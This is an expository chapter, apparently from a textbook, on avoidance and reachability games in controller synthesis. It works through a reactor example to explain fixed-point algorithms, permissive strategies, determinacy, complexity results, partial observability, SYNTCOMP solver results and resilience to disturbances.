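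In a reachability game, one player tries to force a visit to a set of states. An avoidance game is a reachability game in which the environment is the player trying to reach B. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the book's most fundamental result. The book grew out of a survey, *Games on Graphs* (Fijalkow, Aiswarya and colleagues, 2023).

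An algorithm whose running time is linear in the size of the graph can still be too slow if the graph is very large. A plant with 40 valves, each open or shut, has about a trillion states, so just listing the transitions may be impossible.

### Why the answer is correct

The algorithm is correct if the agent can win from every state of W and cannot win from any state of A.

The algorithm stopped without adding any state in W to A. So in each state in W, the agent has at least one action after which every possible next state is outside A, and therefore in W. If the agent always chooses such an action, a run that starts in W stays in W. The algorithm put all the failure states, B, into A at the start, so W contains none of them and the agent wins.

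For the other direction, the rank of a state in A is the number of the round in which it joined. Failure states have rank 0. In the reactor, level 4 has rank 1 and level 3 has rank 2. From a state of rank i > 0, the environment can respond to any action of the agent by moving to a state of rank i − 1 or less, because the algorithm added the state only once this was true. If the environment always responds this way, the rank falls at every step and the run reaches B after at most i steps.

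The second argument shows that the agent loses however it chooses its actions, even if it remembers the whole run, can compute without limit or knows the environment's plan in advance. From level 3, for example, the environment responds to *run* with level 5 and to *cool* with level 4.

The ranks also bound how far ahead an agent would have to look. Every round but the last adds at least one state, so no rank exceeds the number of states outside B. If the environment can force a failure, it can do so within that many steps. The limit that Laurence and colleagues set on the length of runs therefore does no harm in a history-independent environment.

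An engineer can check the result without trusting the program that computed it. To confirm that the reactor is safe when it starts at level 0, the engineer only has to check that {0, 1, 2} contains no failure state and that cooling at each of the three levels leads back into the set. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* calls such a set closed, meaning that the opponent has no move out of it and the other player always has a move that stays inside. Lamport's buffer proof has the same form, but he was checking a finished program. Here the agent's actions have yet to be chosen, so each state needs only one action that stays in the set.

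Ranks can also serve as evidence when the answer is negative. To show that level 3 is lost, an engineer only has to check that every action there can lead to level 4 or 5, and that every action at level 4 can lead to level 5.

### Strategies without memory

The model allows an agent to use the whole run so far, but the winning agent in the proof uses only the current state. Memory would not let it win from more states, because W already contains every state from which any agent can win, and this agent wins from all of them. As long as the run has not failed, its past does not affect what may happen next or what counts as a failure.

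The agent can also use the same rule from every state of W, so the operators of a plant that may be restarted at different heat levels do not need a separate controller for each level.

Both facts depend on the choice of states. In the sealed-file example, the agent needs no memory if the monitor's record is part of the state, but otherwise it has to remember whether a seal has arrived.

History-dependent environments are harder to handle, because there may be no finite record of everything relevant about the past. Stewart notes in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems* that the design problem becomes undecidable for his history-dependent environments if nothing limits the length of runs.

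### The most permissive strategy

A winning strategy names one action for each state, which is often more specific than necessary. At level 0 the reactor's agent can run or cool without risk. A permissive strategy gives a set of actions for each state and leaves the choice among them open. For an avoidance game, define

P(e) = {α ∈ Ac : τ(e, α) ⊆ W} for each e in W

P contains the actions that keep the agent in the winning region. In the reactor, P(0) contains both *run* and *cool*, while P(1) and P(2) contain only *cool*. These sets can be read from the table of ruled-out actions, because P contains the actions that the algorithm never rules out at winning levels. In the file game, the agent may close or wait in e0 and e1, but it must close in e2, where the writing flag is up.

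An agent that starts in W wins exactly when it chooses an action from P(e) in every state e that its runs can reach. If it always does so, it never leaves W. If it ever chooses another action, the environment can respond by moving to a lost state and force a failure from there. This also covers agents with memory, which may sometimes run at level 0 and sometimes cool.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) calls a permissive strategy maximally permissive if it includes all the winning strategies, as P does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the maximally permissive strategy of a safety game as unique and memoryless. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) obtains this strategy by forbidding only the moves that leave the winning region.

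Such a strategy exists because safe choices can be combined freely. If two actions both keep the agent in W, it can alternate between them in any pattern and stay in W.

With goals, no rule of this kind permits all the winning agents and only those. Suppose an agent can either *wait*, which leaves everything unchanged, or *go*, which takes it to the goal. It wins however many times it waits, as long as it eventually goes. A rule that always permits both actions also permits waiting forever, which loses. A rule that forbids waiting, or permits it only up to some limit, excludes agents that would have won by going later.

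*Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) deals with this difficulty in parity games, a broad class in which the winner depends on what happens infinitely often. If one strategy counts as more permissive than another only when it allows everything the other allows, a parity game may have no most permissive winning strategy. The paper instead attaches a penalty to blocking moves and looks for a winning strategy with the lowest penalty. This always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the chosen penalties.

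For avoidance, P separates the safety requirement from the designer's other goals. Another program can choose among the permitted actions to raise power output or cut costs, and the reactor does not melt down in the model whichever ones it chooses. A shield around a learned agent relies on the same property.

The permissive strategy also shows which extra actions a better plant would allow. Suppose that, with new pumps, cooling at level 3 kept the heat at 3 or lowered it to 2. The winning region would grow to {0, 1, 2, 3}. The agent could then also run at level 1, since levels 2 and 3 would both be winning. Running at level 2 would remain forbidden, because it could still lead to level 4.

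### Why one side can always win

In the reactor, the agent has a winning strategy from levels 0, 1 and 2, and the environment has one from every other level. A game is *determined* if one of the players has a winning strategy. The correctness proof shows that every finite avoidance game with alternating moves is determined from every state, because each state is in either W or A and the proof gives a winning strategy in both cases.

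If the agent has no winning strategy, then every agent fails against some behaviour of the environment, but a different behaviour might be needed to defeat each one. Determinacy guarantees that a single strategy of the environment defeats them all. A designer who learns that no agent can succeed can therefore ask for that strategy and study it. For the reactor at level 3, it would show that the problem is what cooling does at that level.

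If for each strategy of the environment some agent avoids failure against it, then a single agent avoids failure against every strategy, without needing to know which one it faces.

Determinacy can fail in games with infinitely many moves if the winning condition is complicated enough. Büchi and Landweber, who published on such games in the late 1960s, remark that one can use the axiom of choice to construct a game in which neither player has a winning strategy. Avoidance conditions are too simple for this to happen, so one player always has a winning strategy in an avoidance game.

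It can also fail in a much simpler way, when the players move at the same time. In the game of matching pennies, each of two players secretly turns a coin to heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A pressure tank can have the same structure. Suppose that the agent must open one of two relief valves, and at the same moment a fault blocks one of them. The tank bursts if the agent has opened the blocked valve:

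| | fault blocks the left valve | fault blocks the right valve |
|---|---|---|
| agent opens the left valve | burst | safe |
| agent opens the right valve | safe | burst |

A deterministic agent must commit to one valve, and it fails if the fault blocks that valve, so it has no winning strategy. The environment has no winning strategy either, because whichever valve it blocks, some agent opens the other. If the moves alternated, whoever moved second would win.

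The backward algorithm is still useful here. It treats the environment as if it moved second, so both actions can lead to a burst and the starting state is outside the winning region. The result correctly shows that no deterministic agent can be certain of success, but we can no longer conclude from it that the environment can force a failure.

An agent that chooses its valve by tossing a coin survives with probability one half, whatever the environment does. No deterministic agent can guarantee odds this good, but the risk still accumulates if the agent faces the same choice repeatedly.

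Permissive strategies are harder to describe for such games, because a rule may have to restrict how often the agent takes a risk as well as which actions it may take. The games studied in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) include ones in which the agent must eventually stay inside a set of states forever. According to the paper, a winning strategy may keep choosing an action that could lead outside the set, but only if the probabilities of choosing it have a finite sum over all visits to the state. Probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would satisfy this condition, but a probability of 1/100 on every visit would not.

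### From circuits to agents

Computing a strategy from a requirement is an older idea than the study of agents. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked for a method for building circuits from their specifications. Walukiewicz, in *Synthesis with finite automata*, describes the problem as building a device that reads an endless sequence of bits and writes another. The device must work "on-line", producing each output bit before it reads the next input bit. The specification is a logical formula that relates the two sequences.

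The problem is a game because the device must work on-line. In one of Walukiewicz's examples, the output must contain finitely many 1s if and only if the input contains infinitely many. Every complete input sequence has a suitable output, which can be all 0s if the input has infinitely many 1s and all 1s otherwise. But no device working on-line can meet the requirement. An opponent can send 0s until the device writes a 1, which it must eventually do in case the 0s never end. The opponent then sends a single 1 and goes back to sending 0s. Repeating this gives both sequences infinitely many 1s, which violates the requirement.

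Robert McNaughton proposed treating Church's problem as a game between the device and its surroundings. He attempted a solution in a 1965 report, but Lawrence Landweber found an error in it. Büchi and Landweber's 1967 report, *Solving sequential conditions by finite-state strategies*, stated their main result, that every finite-state game is determined and the winner has a strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. They published a full solution under the same title in 1969.

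In these games, the winner depends on which states of an automaton occur infinitely often, so the result covers far more than avoidance. The theorem came with an algorithm that decides who wins and constructs the winner's automaton. The authors regarded the guarantee of a finite-state strategy as a new kind of result in game theory, where research had focused mostly on whether winning strategies exist and much less on how simple they can be. The winner's automaton may need memory. For example, an agent that has to visit two rooms infinitely often from a corridor between them must remember which room it visited last. Avoidance is a special case in which a single memory state is enough.

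Ramadge and Wonham brought the question to industrial control in the 1980s, under the name of supervisory control. The designer in Church's problem builds the whole device, whereas in theirs a machine, called the plant, already exists, and a finite automaton describes everything it can do. The task, as Walukiewicz presents it, is to find a second automaton, the controller, such that the two together satisfy the specification. The controller may be unable to block or observe some of the plant's actions.

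These restrictions make the problem realistic. A controller that could block everything would prevent any accident by stopping the plant. When a controller cannot block a rise in temperature, it has to block the earlier action that makes a dangerous rise possible. The backward algorithm does the same when it rules out running at level 1 because of what could happen at level 3. A controller that works by blocking is also permissive, since it allows every action it does not forbid.

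Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) addressed the problem for programs. A reactive program, such as an operating system or a communication protocol, keeps responding to its surroundings instead of computing one answer and stopping. They wrote the specification in linear temporal logic, which engineers already used to check finished programs. Earlier methods of deriving programs from temporal logic had looked for some behaviour that satisfied the formula, in effect assuming favourable inputs. Pnueli and Rosner required the program to satisfy it for every sequence of inputs. This extends the standard of success on every run to any requirement the logic can express, but it takes much more computation than avoidance. Tools were slow to appear, and the first competition between them took place in 2014, on roughly 500 benchmark problems.

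In the late 1990s, Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic, whose formulas can express that a strategy exists. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ G ¬failure means that the agent has a strategy that avoids failure forever, whatever the others do. In the reactor, it is true at levels 0, 1 and 2 and false elsewhere, and a program can evaluate it by computing the same greatest fixed point. The brackets can also contain several agents, so one can ask whether two controllers can together prevent a meltdown that neither can prevent alone.

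The logic allows simultaneous moves, so its formulas can describe the tank with two valves. "The agent can avoid a burst" and "the environment can force a burst" are separate formulas, and both are false for this tank.

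## How hard the problem is, and what limited sight and memory cost

The backward algorithm is fast because it assumes that the designer has a list of all the transitions, that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the agent can see which state the environment is in. If the designer lacks the list or the agent can't see the state, the computation needed can grow exponentially. If the next state may depend on the whole run, there are maintenance tasks that no general method can settle.

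### The agent design problem

The agent design problem takes an environment and a task and asks whether some agent succeeds on every run. It is a yes-or-no question, and complexity theorists sort such questions into classes by the time or memory that a computer needs as the input grows:

- NL contains the problems that a computer can solve by guessing its way forward while remembering only a few positions in the input. Finding a path through a maze is the standard example.
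- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In co-NP, every no answer has such a proof.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

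NL lies within P, P lies within both NP and co-NP, and all four lie within PSPACE. Most researchers expect P, NP and PSPACE to differ, though nobody has proved it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Some problems are undecidable, which means no program answers every case correctly. An undecidable problem may still be recursively enumerable. In that case, some program eventually confirms every yes answer but runs forever on some cases where the answer is no.

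The difficulty of achievement and maintenance tasks depends on whether the number of actions is limited, whether the environment is history-dependent, and whether it is deterministic.

| Setting | Nondeterministic environment | Deterministic environment |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the number of actions | achievement: undecidable but recursively enumerable; maintenance: not even recursively enumerable | the same |
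| A limit on the number of actions | PSPACE-complete | NP-complete |
| A limit, and a history-independent environment | P-complete | NL-complete |

Laurence and colleagues note that achievement and maintenance are equally hard when there is a limit. The bottom row is the familiar case of a deterministic, history-independent environment, where the agent only has to find a path through a graph, as in a maze. If an action can lead to several next states, the designer needs something like the backward algorithm. This still takes polynomial time, but the problem is P-complete, so sharing the work among many processors probably doesn't make it much faster.

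### Why unlimited runs can be undecidable

Stewart only hints at how to prove that unlimited maintenance is undecidable, suggesting that the proof start from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method solves this problem for every program.

The proof needs an environment with only two states, *fine* and *failed*, and one action, *wait*. Given any computer program, the transition rule simulates the program's first n steps after the agent's nth action. The next state is *failed* if the program has stopped by then and *fine* otherwise. The agent can avoid *failed* exactly when the program never stops, so a method that could decide whether the agent can succeed at any given maintenance task would also solve the halting problem. If *failed* is the goal instead, the agent can reach it exactly when the program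 stops, so unlimited achievement is also undecidable.

Achievement is recursively enumerable because an agent that is sure to reach its goal always does so within some fixed number of steps, N. Otherwise there would be unfinished runs of every length, and since each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, at least one run would go on forever without reaching the goal. A program can therefore test N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it will eventually find such an agent if one exists.

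For maintenance, the same search confirms the no answers. If no agent can avoid the failure states, the environment can force a failure within some number of steps, and the search will find that number. No search can confirm all the yes answers, because a designer could then run both searches side by side and settle every case, which is impossible.

The problem is undecidable only when runs are unlimited and the rule can compute with an unlimited history. Avoiding failure forever on a finite graph is easy, as the backward algorithm shows. It stays easy when the designer receives a history-independent rule as a program, as long as the states are listed, because the designer can run the program once for each state and action and record the results. For the file, this takes 12 program calls. History also doesn't make the problem undecidable when a finite monitor can record everything relevant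 about it. In the halting example, the rule depends on how far the simulated program has got, which no finite monitor can record for every program.

### Why a limit still leaves a hard problem

If the agent is limited to b actions, a computer can in principle examine every run. In a deterministic environment, a successful list of b actions proves that the task can be done. A computer can check the list by following the single run it produces, so the problem is in NP.

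If the environment can respond in more than one way, a fixed list of actions is not enough, because the agent may need a different action after each response. With two possible responses at every step, each strategy has more than 10^15 possible runs of 50 steps. A computer can explore these possibilities one at a time and discard each before starting the next. The search may take a very long time, but it needs little memory, so the problem is in PSPACE.

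Stewart proves that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE by using alternating Turing machines, which are idealised computers that may have two options at a step. At an *existential* step, the machine accepts its input if at least one option leads to acceptance, while at a *universal* step both must. Alternating machines running in polynomial time are already known to solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, so Stewart only needs to turn any such machine, together with its input, into a maintenance task.

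The agent makes the existential choices through its two actions, *left* and *right*. The environment makes the universal choices, and its next state, also *left* or *right*, records each one. At each step, the transition rule replays the machine's computation using the choices recorded in the run to determine which states may come next. If the machine rejects, the environment enters a third state, the failure state. The agent has a winning strategy exactly when the machine accepts its input.

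The environment in this proof has only three states. The run stores the computation, and the transition rule reads it.

Because the construction is so small, Stewart could classify the maintenance problem by the number of states and actions:

| States | Actions | Complexity with a limit of b actions | Complexity with a limit of 2^b actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |
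| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |
| 1 | any number | trivial | trivial |

With two states, one of which is the failure state, the environment has only one harmless response. Each list of actions therefore has at most one safe run, and the designer only has to find a good list. With only one action, the agent has nothing to decide, and a single failed run proves that the answer is no. Achievement tasks have the same classification.

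These results mean that a designer cannot make the problem easy just by simplifying the states and actions. Stewart concludes that any useful restriction must apply to something else, most obviously the transition rule. Requiring the rule to run in linear time is not enough, because his proofs still work. The problem does become easy if the rule must be history independent, as the bottom row of the first table shows.

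The right-hand column of Stewart's table covers much longer runs, with a limit of 2^b actions, or about a trillion when b = 40. He includes them because he argues that achievement tasks usually have to finish quickly, while a maintenance task should continue for a long time. Each class in this column allows exponentially more time or memory than the class to its left. Even with two states and one action, when there is only one run to follow, the problem provably has no polynomial-time solution.

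Stewart also had to repair the original formulation of the problem. In his 2000 paper, Wooldridge tried to consider only environments whose run length is polynomial in the number of states times the number of actions. Stewart objects that this does not make sense. Any finite length is below some polynomial, so the condition excludes no environment with finite runs. He made the limit b on run length an explicit part of the input and included its value in the input's size.

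The other gap concerned the form in which the designer receives the transition rule. A table with an entry for every run could be exponentially long, so Stewart represents the rule as a program that must run in polynomial time. No general method can check whether a program does so, so he supplies a number k with each program and stops it after n^k + k steps on an input of length n. With these repairs, Wooldridge's proofs that the limited problems are PSPACE-complete essentially still hold.

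The optimistic standard, which requires only that at least one run succeed, is easier to check. Stewart shows that the achievement problem is NP-complete under this standard, even in a nondeterministic environment, since one successful run is a short proof that success is possible.

### Agents that see only part of the state

So far we have assumed that the agent always knows which state the environment is in. Most moderately complex environments, including the physical world and the internet, are only partially observable (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013, lecture slides). An agent that receives the same readings in two situations has to do the same thing in both.

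Jamroga (2003), in *Some Remarks on Alternating Temporal Epistemic Logic*, uses a three-card game to show what goes wrong if the theory ignores this. The ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. Two players receive one card each. The first player may then keep their card or trade it for the one left over, without seeing the opponent's card.

In every deal, one of these two moves wins. For example, a player with an ace should keep it against a king and trade it against a queen. The logic Jamroga was examining let a strategy depend on the actual deal, so it implied that the first player could always win. But the player sees only their own card, which is compatible with two deals, and keeping wins in one while trading wins in the other. Any deterministic strategy based only on that card therefore wins exactly three of the six deals.

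Jamroga's remedy was to require the same action after histories that look the same to the agent, though he added that this is not quite enough. Suppose the first player holds the ace and the opponent the king. "Always keep" meets the requirement and wins from this deal, but the player cannot know that it will. To be certain of winning, the player needs a strategy that wins from every deal they cannot rule out.

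This suggests a general method, in which the agent keeps track of every state that the environment may be in. Planning researchers call this set a *belief state*. Suppose that the set is K, the agent performs action α, and the sensor then shows reading o. With *see* as the function that gives the reading for each state, the new set is

K′ = {e′ : e′ ∈ τ(e, α) for some e ∈ K, and see(e′) = o}

The agent plays an avoidance game on these sets. It chooses an action, and the environment chooses one of the possible readings. A set counts as a failure if it contains any failure state, because then some run with the same actions and readings has failed. The agent always knows its belief state, so the game has full observation and the backward algorithm solves it.

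For example, suppose that the reactor's operator has a sensor that shows only "low" at heat levels 0 and 1 and "high" at levels 2 to 4. A meltdown, at level 5, is obvious. The reactor starts at level 0, and the agent knows this. The rules of the reactor give the following belief states:

| Levels the reactor may be at | After *run* | After *cool* |
|---|---|---|
| {0} | low: {1}; high: {2} | low: {0} |
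| {1} | high: {2, 3} | low: {0, 1} |
| {2} | high: {3, 4} | low: {1}; high: {2} |
| {0, 1} | low: {1}; high: {2, 3} | low: {0, 1} |

Level 3 is a failure, so the agent must keep it out of the set of levels it considers possible. It can safely run the plant only when that set is {0}. After one run, the set is {1} or {2}, and the agent must cool. Cooling may leave the set at {1} or {2} or eventually bring it to {0, 1}, but never back to {0}, because a low reading doesn't distinguish level 0 from level 1. The agent can therefore run the plant only once and must then cool forever, even if the reactor has been at level 0 for years.

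An agent that uses only the current reading cannot run the plant at all, because it would have to run it at every low reading, including at level 1, from which the heat can jump to level 3.

A sensor with only two readings can be good enough if it divides the levels in the right place. Suppose it separates level 0 from all the others. An agent with no memory can then run whenever the heat is at 0 and cool otherwise, and it is as safe as an agent that sees the exact level. The permissive strategy allows running only at level 0, so the sensor has to separate 0 from 1 and 2, but not 1 from 2.

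*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) studies such memoryless agents. In each state, the agent observes a set of features, such as an edge in an image or a signal from a sensor. Each feature allows some actions, and the agent may take any action that at least one observed feature allows. A feature can therefore allow an action only if the action is safe wherever the feature appears. The feature "low" cannot allow running the reactor, because it also appears at level 1. If the designer added a feature that appeared only at level 0, that feature could allow running.

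### What partial observation costs

An environment with n states has 2^n − 1 non-empty sets of states. The reactor has six levels, so it has 63 sets, but a safe agent needs only the four in the table. Larger systems can have too many sets for the method to be practical.

In *Complexity of Conditional Planning under Partial Observability and Infinite Executions*, Rintanen compares how hard endless maintenance is with full and with partial observation. His systems have n true-or-false variables, and formulas describe the actions' effects. The formulas can be short even when the 2^n states would be too many to list. Deciding whether a winning strategy exists is EXP-complete with full observation and 2-EXP-complete with partial observation. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and 2-EXP allows doubly exponential time.

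The upper limits come from the backward algorithm, which runs on up to 2^n states with full observation and up to 2^(2^n) belief states with partial observation. For the plant with 40 valves, the second number has more than 300 billion digits.

To prove the problems are also this hard, Rintanen encodes a Turing machine's computation as a planning problem and adds a counter for its steps. Every state is permitted until the counter runs out. After that, only accepting states are permitted, and an extra action lets the agent stay in one. The agent can avoid the failure states forever only if the machine accepts. With n variables the counter can reach 2^n, but under partial observation it can be exponentially longer, because the belief state can store it.

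Even so, the problem remains decidable, whereas planning under partial observation for the best *expected* reward over an endless run is undecidable in general. According to Rintanen, this is because a worst-case requirement applies to each run separately, while an expected cost depends on the probabilities of all the runs together. Some limits on cost also fit the worst-case form. For example, to keep the total cost of any ten successive actions below a limit, the designer can store the last ten costs in the state, as a monitor would.

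An agent needs to remember only its belief state to avoid failure states, but it may need more memory if it has to visit a goal again and again. In an example of Rintanen's, the environment may be in any of three states, a, b or c, the goal is b, and the agent observes nothing. One action swaps b and c, and another swaps a and b. The belief state is always {a, b, c}, but an agent that always performs the same action may never visit b. It has to alternate between the two actions, so it must also remember which one it performed last.

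### Agents with little memory

An agent that can base each action on the whole run so far can be impossible to build, because its rule may need a separate entry for each history. If the environment has two possible responses at each step, an agent that performs 12 actions may have to choose in 4,095 different histories. Laurence and colleagues therefore studied agents with limited memory in history-dependent environments, still with a limit on the number of actions.

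A *reactive* agent chooses its action from the current state alone. A table with one action per state describes it completely, and for the file there are only 3^4 = 81 such tables. In a deterministic environment, deciding whether a successful reactive agent exists is NP-complete, as it is for agents with full memory. In a nondeterministic environment, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that lies between NP and PSPACE. Problems in this class involve deciding whether there is a short object x such that every short object y passes an easy test. Here x is the agent's table, and y is a run the agent might produce.

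Their proof also shows how forgetting changes the game. The agent and the environment take turns setting variables in a logical formula, each from its own set, and the formula is evaluated at the end. Suppose the environment sets y₁, the agent then sets x₂, and the run fails unless the two are equal. An agent with full memory copies y₁ and wins. A reactive agent knows only that it is time to set x₂, so it always gives x₂ the same value, and the environment can choose a different value for y₁. In effect, the reactive agent makes all its choices before the environment makes any, which reduces the game to one move each.

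The problem is thus probably easier for reactive agents, but there may be no reactive agent that succeeds even where an agent with more memory would. This cannot happen in avoidance tasks if the environment is history-independent and the agent can fully observe it, because a memoryless agent then succeeds whenever any agent does.

A *k-reactive* agent uses the last k states and the actions between them. Suppose the other program opens the file only once, as in the earlier example. A 2-reactive agent that has just seen e1, *wait*, e0 knows that the program has finished with the file, so the agent can safely start writing. If the agent later closes the file and waits for one step, it sees only e0, *wait*, e0. It could also have seen this sequence before the other program began, so it no longer knows that opening the file is safe.

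For any fixed k, the problem is exactly as hard as for reactive agents, because the designer can treat each window of k states as a single state. But the table grows quickly with k. With n state-action pairs, it may need on the order of n^k entries, or about 1,700 for the file with k = 3. Reactive agents face the same difficulty when the environment is large. Laurence and colleagues cite Matthew Ginsberg's (1989) argument that such agents will not scale because they require such large representations.

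An *oblivious* agent observes nothing and chooses each action based only on how many it has already performed. For achievement tasks with a limit, the problem is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete, or NP-complete if the environment is deterministic. Without a stated limit, the problem is undecidable in history-dependent environments. It is decidable in history-independent environments, but PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE) for tasks that combine a goal with a failure set.

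A timer can control the reactor as well as the agent with the low/high sensor does. It runs the plant at the first step and cools at every later one. After the first step, the heat is at level 1 or 2, and cooling then keeps it between 0 and 2. The agent with the low/high sensor cannot run the plant more than once either, even with full memory. The sensor that separates level 0 from the rest lets even a reactive agent run the plant repeatedly.

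### What solvers manage

Stewart thought NP-complete problems were manageable in some practical cases, because heuristic programs can solve quite large instances, but he thought PSPACE-complete problems were beyond such programs. Results from the annual Reactive Synthesis Competition suggest that he was too pessimistic, at least about the kinds of specification that researchers submit.

The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP) tests programs that build a controller from a specification or report that none exists. According to *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019), the first two contests covered only safety properties, and the organisers added full linear temporal logic (LTL) in 2016. Deciding whether a controller exists for an LTL formula is 2-EXP-complete, so in the worst case it is much harder than the problems Stewart thought were out of reach.

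Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, report the results for 2018 to 2021. Each program had an hour per problem, and a separate program checked the controllers that it built. The winner's share of solved LTL problems was high throughout:

| Year | LTL problems | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 286 | 93% |
| 2019 | 346 | 94% |
| 2020 | 346 | 98% |
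| 2021 | 942 | 90% |

In 2021, the organisers generated larger versions of existing problems to see how well the programs scale, so the drop that year does not mean that the programs became worse. Most of the specifications were still small. The median one had four input signals and three outputs, while the largest had 70 inputs and 64 outputs. The games also assume perfect information, so the results can't be used to judge how well the programs would cope with a poor sensor.

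For tasks that only require avoiding failure states, progress has mostly been in how programs store sets of states. One competition entrant, Simple BDD Solver, uses the classical fixed-point algorithm with binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of states as a compact network of yes-or-no tests instead of listing each state. The competition's safety track received no new programs or updates after 2018.

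Decision diagrams also made a large difference in parity games. In 2021, the organisers set 217 games they had chosen for their difficulty. Knor, which uses decision diagrams, solved 216 of them, while Strix, the leading program for LTL, solved 150.

Avoidance games also help solve harder problems. In *bounded synthesis*, a program translates an LTL formula into an automaton in which a run satisfies the formula if it visits rejecting states only finitely often. The program then counts more than b such visits as a failure, which makes the problem an avoidance game. If the agent cannot win, the program raises b and tries again. Such programs led the LTL track in 2017, but programs that translate the formula into a parity game have since overtaken them.

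Strix, which takes the parity-game approach, came first in every LTL ranking from 2018 to 2021. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2025) report in *SemML* that their program, also called SemML, has since ended Strix's long domination of the tracks where programs only have to decide whether a controller exists. SemML also translates formulas into automata, but it adds machine learning.

Jacobs and colleagues write that a synthesised system is correct by construction and so needs no testing or verification, but that companies had adopted neither the method nor the researchers' prototype tools. A company would still have to test whether the real plant behaves as the model predicts.

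## Modelling the environment as opponent, as chance or as bound by assumptions

The programs in the synthesis competition look for an agent that succeeds whatever its environment does, which is why researchers treat the environment as an opponent. The argument for this strict requirement has two premises:

1. The designer cannot predict which of the possible next states will occur.
2. No failure is acceptable.

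If both are true, the agent has to win against every choice the environment could make.

### Testing the premises

Most environments are unpredictable. Leuştean notes that an agent has at best partial control of its environment, so the same action performed twice in seemingly identical circumstances may have entirely different effects. But a designer who cannot predict the next state usually knows something about it. An engineer may not know when a pump will fail but still know that such pumps fail about once in ten years, or that they fail only after someone has skipped their maintenance. The transition function τ cannot represent either fact.

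Environments range from cooperative to hostile. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) point out that when engineers build a large system in modules, the environment of one component is the rest of the system, which should cooperate with it. A program that must withstand intruders has a real opponent, because an intruder looks for a sequence of events that nobody prepared for, however rarely it used to occur.

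Treating every failure as unacceptable is a choice rather than a fact about the plant. People accept small risks from planes, dams and medicines, and would have none of these if they insisted on certainty. But anyone who accepts some risk has to say how much, and that usually requires probabilities.

The conclusion also depends on which next states τ includes. An unsafe agent can look safe if τ leaves out possible next states, but never because it includes extra ones. A careful designer will therefore add every event they cannot rule out, which leads to the main objection to the opponent model.

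### When any part may fail

Suppose the reactor's pump can fail at any step, and a failure during cooling raises the heat by one level. Cooling at level 2 can then lead to level 3, which was already lost, so level 2 is lost too. The same reasoning applies to level 1 and then to level 0. The environment can make the pump fail at every step, so the agent has no winning strategy from any level.

*Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann, 2017) describes a basic obstacle to using synthesis in practice. A controller has to cope with disturbances, such as a broken actuator, so the model must let the environment cause them. An environment modelled as an opponent can then cause them at will. The designer could model how rarely disturbances occur, but that is difficult and makes the game much larger.

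One reply is that the negative answer is correct. If the pump can keep failing, no controller can guarantee that the core won't melt, and the plant needs a second pump. But both pumps can fail, so the designer eventually has to decide which combinations of failures to ignore.

Dallal, Neider and Tabuada (2016), in *Synthesis of safety controllers robust to unmodeled intermittent disturbances*, count disturbances instead of deciding in advance how to model their source. In their games, a disturbance may occasionally override the agent's move. Neither player controls the disturbances, and the model contains no assumption about how often they occur. A strategy is k-resilient if it wins every run with fewer than k disturbances, and the resilience of a state is the largest k for which the agent has a k-resilient strategy from that state.

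Neider and colleagues compute resilience by working outwards from the lost states, which have resilience 0. They alternate between two rules:

- If a disturbance can take the environment from state e to a state with resilience r, then e has resilience at most r + 1.
- If the environment can force a visit from e to a state with resilience r without any disturbance, then e has resilience at most r.

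For the reactor, levels 3 to 5 have resilience 0. One pump failure leads from level 2 to level 3, so level 2 has resilience 1. An agent that cools at level 1 never reaches level 2 without a failure, so the first rule determines the values of levels 0 and 1.

| Starting level | Resilience | Pump failures the agent can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 0 | already lost |

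In the ordinary game, levels 0, 1 and 2 are equally good. Resilience ranks them, and it also ranks the winning strategies. An agent that runs the plant at level 0 may reach level 2 without any failure, so it can't be sure of surviving even one. To survive two, it has to cool forever, so the most resilient strategy for this reactor produces no power.

Counting disturbances adds little to the computation. The number of calls the algorithm makes to an ordinary game solver grows linearly with the number of states. The algorithm applies to a wide range of games. *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) studies the same question for some games with infinitely many states.

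In an avoidance game, an agent that can survive any finite number of disturbances from a given state can also survive infinitely many, because any failure occurs at a finite step, after only finitely many disturbances. This does not hold for games in general.

A total count of failures does not reflect their spacing. With a stronger pump that always lowered the heat by one level when it worked, the reactor could survive two failures, return to level 0 in two quiet steps, and survive two more. Level 0 would still have resilience 3, because three failures could come in a row. Bloem and colleagues describe an alternative that limits only the number of violations between quiet periods, provided each quiet period is long enough for the system to recover.

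A count also does not remove the need for probabilities when the plant runs for a long time. If the original pump fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000 at each step, the chance of three or more failures is about 8 percent in 1,000 steps and more than 99 percent in 10,000 steps.

### Environments that move at random

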